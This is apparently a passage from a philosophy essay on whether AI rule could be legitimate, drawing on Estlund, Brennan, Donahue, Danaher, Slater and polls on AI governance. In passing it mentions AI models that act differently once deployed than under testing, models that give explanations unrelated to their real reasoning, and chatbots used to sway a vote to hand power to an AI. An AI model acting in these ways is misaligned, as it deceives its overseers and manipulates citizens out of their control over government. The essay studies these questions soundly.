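According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the political philosopher David Estlund thinks arguments for epistocracy typically rest on three claims: there are correct answers to at least some political questions, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that Catholics would not gain a right to rule other people just by having correct views about legislation, and he thinks the same of economists.

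His reason is that a government must be able to justify its power in terms that a wide range of people could accept. Their objections can be mistaken and still count, as long as they aren't crazy or vicious. A man can't block an arrangement because it fails to make him king. But people could reasonably doubt that the pope has superior moral knowledge, so they can block an arrangement that relies on it, even if he does have it. An AI could therefore decide better than people and still lack authority, as long as people could reasonably doubt that it decides better.

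In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Bet On It, Caplan praises Brennan's reply. Brennan says that the fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power, whereas he claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. This works for his own proposal, because voters who pass the test only keep a power they already had. It gives much less support to an AI ruler, because voters' incompetence would be a reason to take a decision away from them, but the AI's supporters would still have to explain why it should go to the AI.

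Estlund also argues, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), that any group of wise people may have a hidden bias. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population would rule more wisely, other things being equal. But the people who get an education may also share biases that outweigh its benefits, especially if most of them are rich, white or male.

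A government could try to fix this by giving extra votes to a sample of educated people that matched the population by race, class and gender. A sceptic could still suspect that the sample contained unusually many racists, which would be hard to test, or that it had some harmful trait nobody had thought of. Estlund argues that such suspicions are often reasonable, given how privileged groups have behaved. A reasonable suspicion defeats the case for extra votes even if it is false.

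This sets a very high standard. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. Estlund accepts that his argument can't show that equal voting produces wiser decisions, and that equal voting would have to be defended on other grounds, such as fairness. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that Estlund doesn't consider the full range of plausible epistocratic views. Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018) that some forms of epistocracy avoid the demographic objection, and that its case against the others depends on questionable factual assumptions.

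Still, the suspicion has some basis, since politically knowledgeable people do seem to be more partisan. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing voters for their observed competence will itself often produce a biased group. For example, if most people who pass an economics test learned the subject from the same textbook, they will share its errors.

### Which objections still apply to an AI?

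Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to such a ruler, so they can't explain what is wrong with every form of epistocracy.

A common objection is that a large group is wiser than a few experts. Aristotle pointed out that even the wisest person would usually decide better after consulting the next wisest. But he allowed an exception for someone so much wiser that others could add nothing, and Donahue's AI fits that exception by definition. Landemore's argument for large and varied groups also fails in this case, because the group could add nothing to the AI's judgment.

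Another objection is that epistocracy insults the people it excludes. If graduates get two votes, everyone else has to accept that their judgment legally counts for less than a neighbour's. Under AI rule no citizen ranks above another, because none of them decides. Many people would find it less humiliating to defer to a machine than to a neighbour, much as they don't mind that a calculator is better at arithmetic.

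It may also be easier to identify a competent AI than a competent person. Kogelmann (2022) argues in *Finding the Epistocrats* that there is no way to identify politically competent citizens. Engineers could at least test an AI before it is given power, although it might behave differently afterwards.

Estlund's worry about hidden bias is harder to dismiss. An AI has no race or social class and gains nothing from a tax cut, but it has a builder and training data, and existing models tend to lean left in tests. People could reasonably suspect an AI of favouring the company that trained it, or of sharing the outlook of the people who wrote its training material. Assuming that the AI decides correctly doesn't remove this objection, because the sceptic doubts that assumption. Donahue's claim is therefore more convincing for objections about insult than for those about bias.

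### The chance to achieve something together

Donahue's own objection rests on the idea that a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, should have an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He holds that no form of epistocracy provides this opportunity, presumably because somebody else makes the important decisions. On this view, epistocracy is flawed even when all its decisions are correct, and better AI could not fix this flaw.

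Britain's campaign against the slave trade illustrates what a people could lose by letting an AI decide. Campaigners formed a national committee in 1787, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If an AI had banned it in 1787, the law would have been just as good and would have come twenty years earlier. But the British would only have obeyed the law, which is a much smaller achievement than winning it themselves.

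The same example shows the argument's main weakness. British ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans into slavery during those twenty years, and few of them would have agreed that Britain's moral record was worth the delay. A people can achieve something morally only if it is free to fail, and other people often suffer for its failures. Donahue identifies a real loss under AI rule, but showing that this loss outweighs the harm an AI would prevent would take a further argument.

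It is also unclear who earns the credit. If Question 7 had passed as narrowly as it failed, it would be odd to call the result an achievement of the almost half of voters who opposed it. Most of the people who signed petitions against the slave trade couldn't vote, so a people can evidently achieve something without much formal power if its rulers respond to pressure. The same might be possible under an AI that responded to petitions. But if the AI's policy were already right, a petition would either change nothing or make the policy worse.

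Under AI rule, people could still take in refugees, fund hospitals or look after their neighbours outside politics. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argues that the vast majority of people already have no real political power, yet don't necessarily lack agency in their lives. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI rule would make life meaningless, but a weaker one to Donahue, who is concerned with what a people does as a whole. Ending an injustice that the state enforces usually takes a change in the law.

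Choosing to delegate could itself be a moral achievement if voters gave up power because they recognised that their mistakes were hurting others and wanted to stop. People admire the framers of constitutions for limiting their own power. Voters who delegated because they were bored with politics, or because a company's advertising persuaded them, would deserve much less credit.

Even an admirable decision to delegate would be only one achievement, and Donahue asks for a record of them. A woman who gives her fortune to a wise charity deserves credit for that choice, but not for every good decision the charity makes over the next fifty years, and her grandchildren deserve no credit at all. If voters regularly reviewed the arrangement, each generation would make its own choice, although renewing the powers of an AI that had always been right would take little courage. The objection is therefore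 strongest against handing over all of government, because an AI that only set lot sizes would leave citizens many other injustices to end.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part, even if officials still sign the decisions. This is milder than Lechterman's AI ruler. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

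Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. The system is efficient, but workers need directions from the software to find anything. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that government could become similar, and he doesn't think it is enough for citizens to know a system's general purpose. A taxpayer who faces an audit should be able to examine and dispute the factors behind it, not just hear that the software is good at catching tax evaders.

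Danaher doubts that the obvious remedies would work. Human reviewers may not understand a complicated system, and if only a few experts do, everyone else has to trust them, which is epistocracy again. Citizens could use their own AI assistants, but they would then depend on whoever built them. He cites the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. People might likewise get the best results from their assistants by deferring to them.

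He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. They could help understaffed agencies find tax evaders, and might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do. He sees a trade-off between these benefits and people's ability to understand and take part, and he is pessimistic about avoiding it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but not by itself. Central banks make this plausible, since anyone can see what happens to inflation even though few people can follow the models behind an interest rate decision.

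The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority leads to the same conclusion. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which discusses superintelligent government, explains that for Raz an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, and can judge it by its track record. Judging by track record works well when people agree on what counts as success. Residents could check whether an AI's lot sizes produced the homes it forecast, but they couldn't use its track record to judge whether it had given the right weight to quiet streets.

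### Authorising what one understands

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) argues that a society governs itself only if it authorises its important decisions. He imagines an AI called Landru that draws on data about the whole population and writes far better laws than politicians do. Politicians start adopting its proposals, and eventually voters give it control of all policy in a referendum.

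Slater compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer has a complaint even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, he would have done nothing wrong, but the choice still wouldn't be hers. Slater thinks that people who want to shape their own lives have reason to care whether their choices are their own, and that a society does too.

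He concludes that authorisation has to be regular and informed. The public needs access to the reasons the AI ranks one policy above another, though some citizens could study them and explain them to the rest. An AI could then draft laws for voters to approve, but voters couldn't authorise the decisions of a system that nobody could explain. A plausible explanation wouldn't be enough, since language models can generate explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers.

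Slater deliberately leaves open how much voters must know, saying that a general direction may be enough in some cases and that others may need more detail. His conclusion about AI depends heavily on this. A capable AI could easily give voters a rough idea of a law, if that is all they need. But if they must understand the main reasons for every law, most laws that parliaments pass today wouldn't meet that standard either.

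### Does politics have correct answers?

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity rejects the assumption that an AI could decide better. In *The Epistemic Impossibility of an Artificial Intelligence Take-over of Democracy* (2023), he argues that AI's role in politics is limited mainly by what it can do, whatever people think it ought to do. He thinks the properly political part of politics isn't a problem that better data or more computing power could solve.

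The conflict over Question 7, between affordable housing and local control, was of this kind. Politicians can offer a compromise, persuade one side to care about the other's problem, or postpone the issue until tempers cool. An AI might do some of this well, but it would be negotiating a settlement, and calling the settlement "correct" would add little.

Innerarity's point doesn't cover everything governments decide. The income averaging behind Robodebt produced false debts whatever anyone's values were, and whether a levee holds doesn't depend on values either. If no policy were ever better than another, voters couldn't make mistakes, and nobody could criticise an AI's policies. The assumption that an AI decides better therefore makes good sense for questions about means, but very little for conflicts between goals.

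### Equality and paternalism

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that democracy has authority because it treats people as equals in a way they can recognise. An AI ruler would treat citizens equally in one sense, because none of them would have any power over the law. But the people who build and maintain the AI would have a good deal of power over the law, and citizens could not restrain them by voting.

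*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority must also remain conditional, granted by a community of relative equals. If people believed an AI was superintelligent, they would defer to it blindly, because hardly anyone would feel qualified to resist its judgment. The article adds that this would damage their self-respect, which rests partly on seeing themselves as people whose claims count.

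Estlund opposes epistocracy, but he doubts that democracy can spare people from being ruled against their will, and he has the same doubt about theories based on equal power. The people who voted for Question 7 still live under zoning rules they tried to change. Their advantage over people ruled by an AI is that they can try again, each with the same number of votes as any opponent.

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Brennan's argument mostly avoids it, because he wants to protect people from other voters' incompetence. An AI that overrules a majority would often also be protecting people from their own choices. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents support a pension scheme that would leave all 100 worse off. Blocking it would protect the other 40 from their neighbours' mistake, but it would also be paternalistic towards the 60 who supported it.

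How objectionable this is depends on the kind of mistake. If the 60 want secure pensions and don't realise that the scheme will go bankrupt, the AI overrides their plan but serves their goal. If they understand the scheme and would accept less money to retire earlier, the AI imposes a different idea of a good life on them. The complaint of paternalism is then much stronger, even if the AI is right about what would make them healthier or richer.

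### Would a vote to delegate be enough?

Suppose Massachusetts held a referendum on letting the AI set lot sizes, 55% voted in favour, and voters could later cancel the arrangement. Citizens would then have given the AI its power, which would largely answer the expert/boss objection. Landa and Pevnick (2019) make the related argument that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of epistocracy, through mechanisms that avoid the objections about disagreement and demographics. Similarly, a resident who suspected the AI of a hidden bias could campaign to remove it, as she could with a politician.

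Brennan's competence principle creates a difficulty here, because voters who are too incompetent to choose a lot size may also be too incompetent to choose an AI. The 45% who voted no could then make the same complaint as the defendant with a bad jury. The best reply is that choosing a good decision-maker is easier than making the decision. A patient who couldn't perform an operation can still compare surgeons' records. But voters often struggle to judge records, as their failure to reward flood prevention suggests.

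A vote does less to solve the problem of understanding. People who approve the AI's general record haven't authorised the particular rules it will make next year. Slater discusses a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, which would hardly meet his demand for regular authorisation. A woman who turned 18 a year after one vote would be 67 at the next. The state could instead hold a yearly vote on the AI's most important rules and publish the reasons for them, but citizens would then do much of the work they meant to hand over.

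Citizens' power to cancel the delegation would preserve their equality only if they could use it in practice. That depends on safeguards such as keeping enough staff to manage without the AI. Even then, the company that maintained the system would have more influence than anyone else between votes.

Consent also weakens the complaint of paternalism, at least for those who gave it. Someone who hands her car keys to a friend before drinking can't object much when he refuses to give them back. The 55% who consented are in her position. The other 45% did not consent, but they are no worse off than the losers of other votes if they can reopen the question.

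When goals conflict, as in the cases Innerarity describes, a referendum can't create a correct answer, but people can agree to accept an arbitrator's answer. If they chose an AI as arbitrator, its rulings would bind them because they had chosen it, whether or not it was wiser than they were.

All these replies require that voters be able to cancel the arrangement even when cancelling is a mistake. By assumption, they would usually get worse housing policy afterwards. Anyone who thinks authority needs the continuing acceptance of the governed has to let them cancel. Brennan has a reason to stop them, because they would be imposing an incompetent decision on everyone else. The two views conflict most directly here, and a more accurate AI would make the conflict worse.

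### Do people want AI to decide?

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In a survey by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, a quarter of respondents preferred AI to politicians for guiding decisions about governing their country, according to Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians*. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) quotes the centre's director, Diego Rubio, who linked this to growing mistrust of governments and said it challenged "the very notion of popular sovereignty". The 2021 survey that Lechterman cites found about twice as much support among Europeans, but it asked about replacing at least some politicians, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years.

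Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* covers a telephone and online poll of likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted with a centre at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Respondents considered a more drastic proposal, to take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. 41% supported it, 49% opposed it, and 10% weren't sure. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 35% to 21%. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that 36% would also let an AI determine Americans' individual rights, including those related to speech.

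That is a lot of support for abolishing most of a legislature's power, but the proposal would lose a referendum even among young voters. As reported, it also left out much that a real proposal would need to specify, including who would build the AI, what its objective would be and whether voters could take the power back.

People seem more comfortable with AI as an assistant than as a decision-maker. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that respondents in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but deeply resistant to letting machines make democratic decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that Americans still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

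Even overwhelming support wouldn't show that AI rule was legitimate. A poll measures what people would like, and someone who prefers an AI to her current legislators may just have a low opinion of them. On Estlund's account, the government must also be able to answer the reasonable objections of those who disagree, however few they are. Nor would low support show that AI rule was illegitimate, since courts sometimes make unpopular decisions that most people still regard as legitimate.

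Whether public support makes delegation legitimate also depends on how people came to give it. Chatbots can shift political opinion, at least for a while. If a proposal to delegate won 55% of the vote after the company that would run the AI had used chatbots to campaign for it, citizens would have good reason to doubt that the public had authorised the delegation, even if officials counted every vote correctly.
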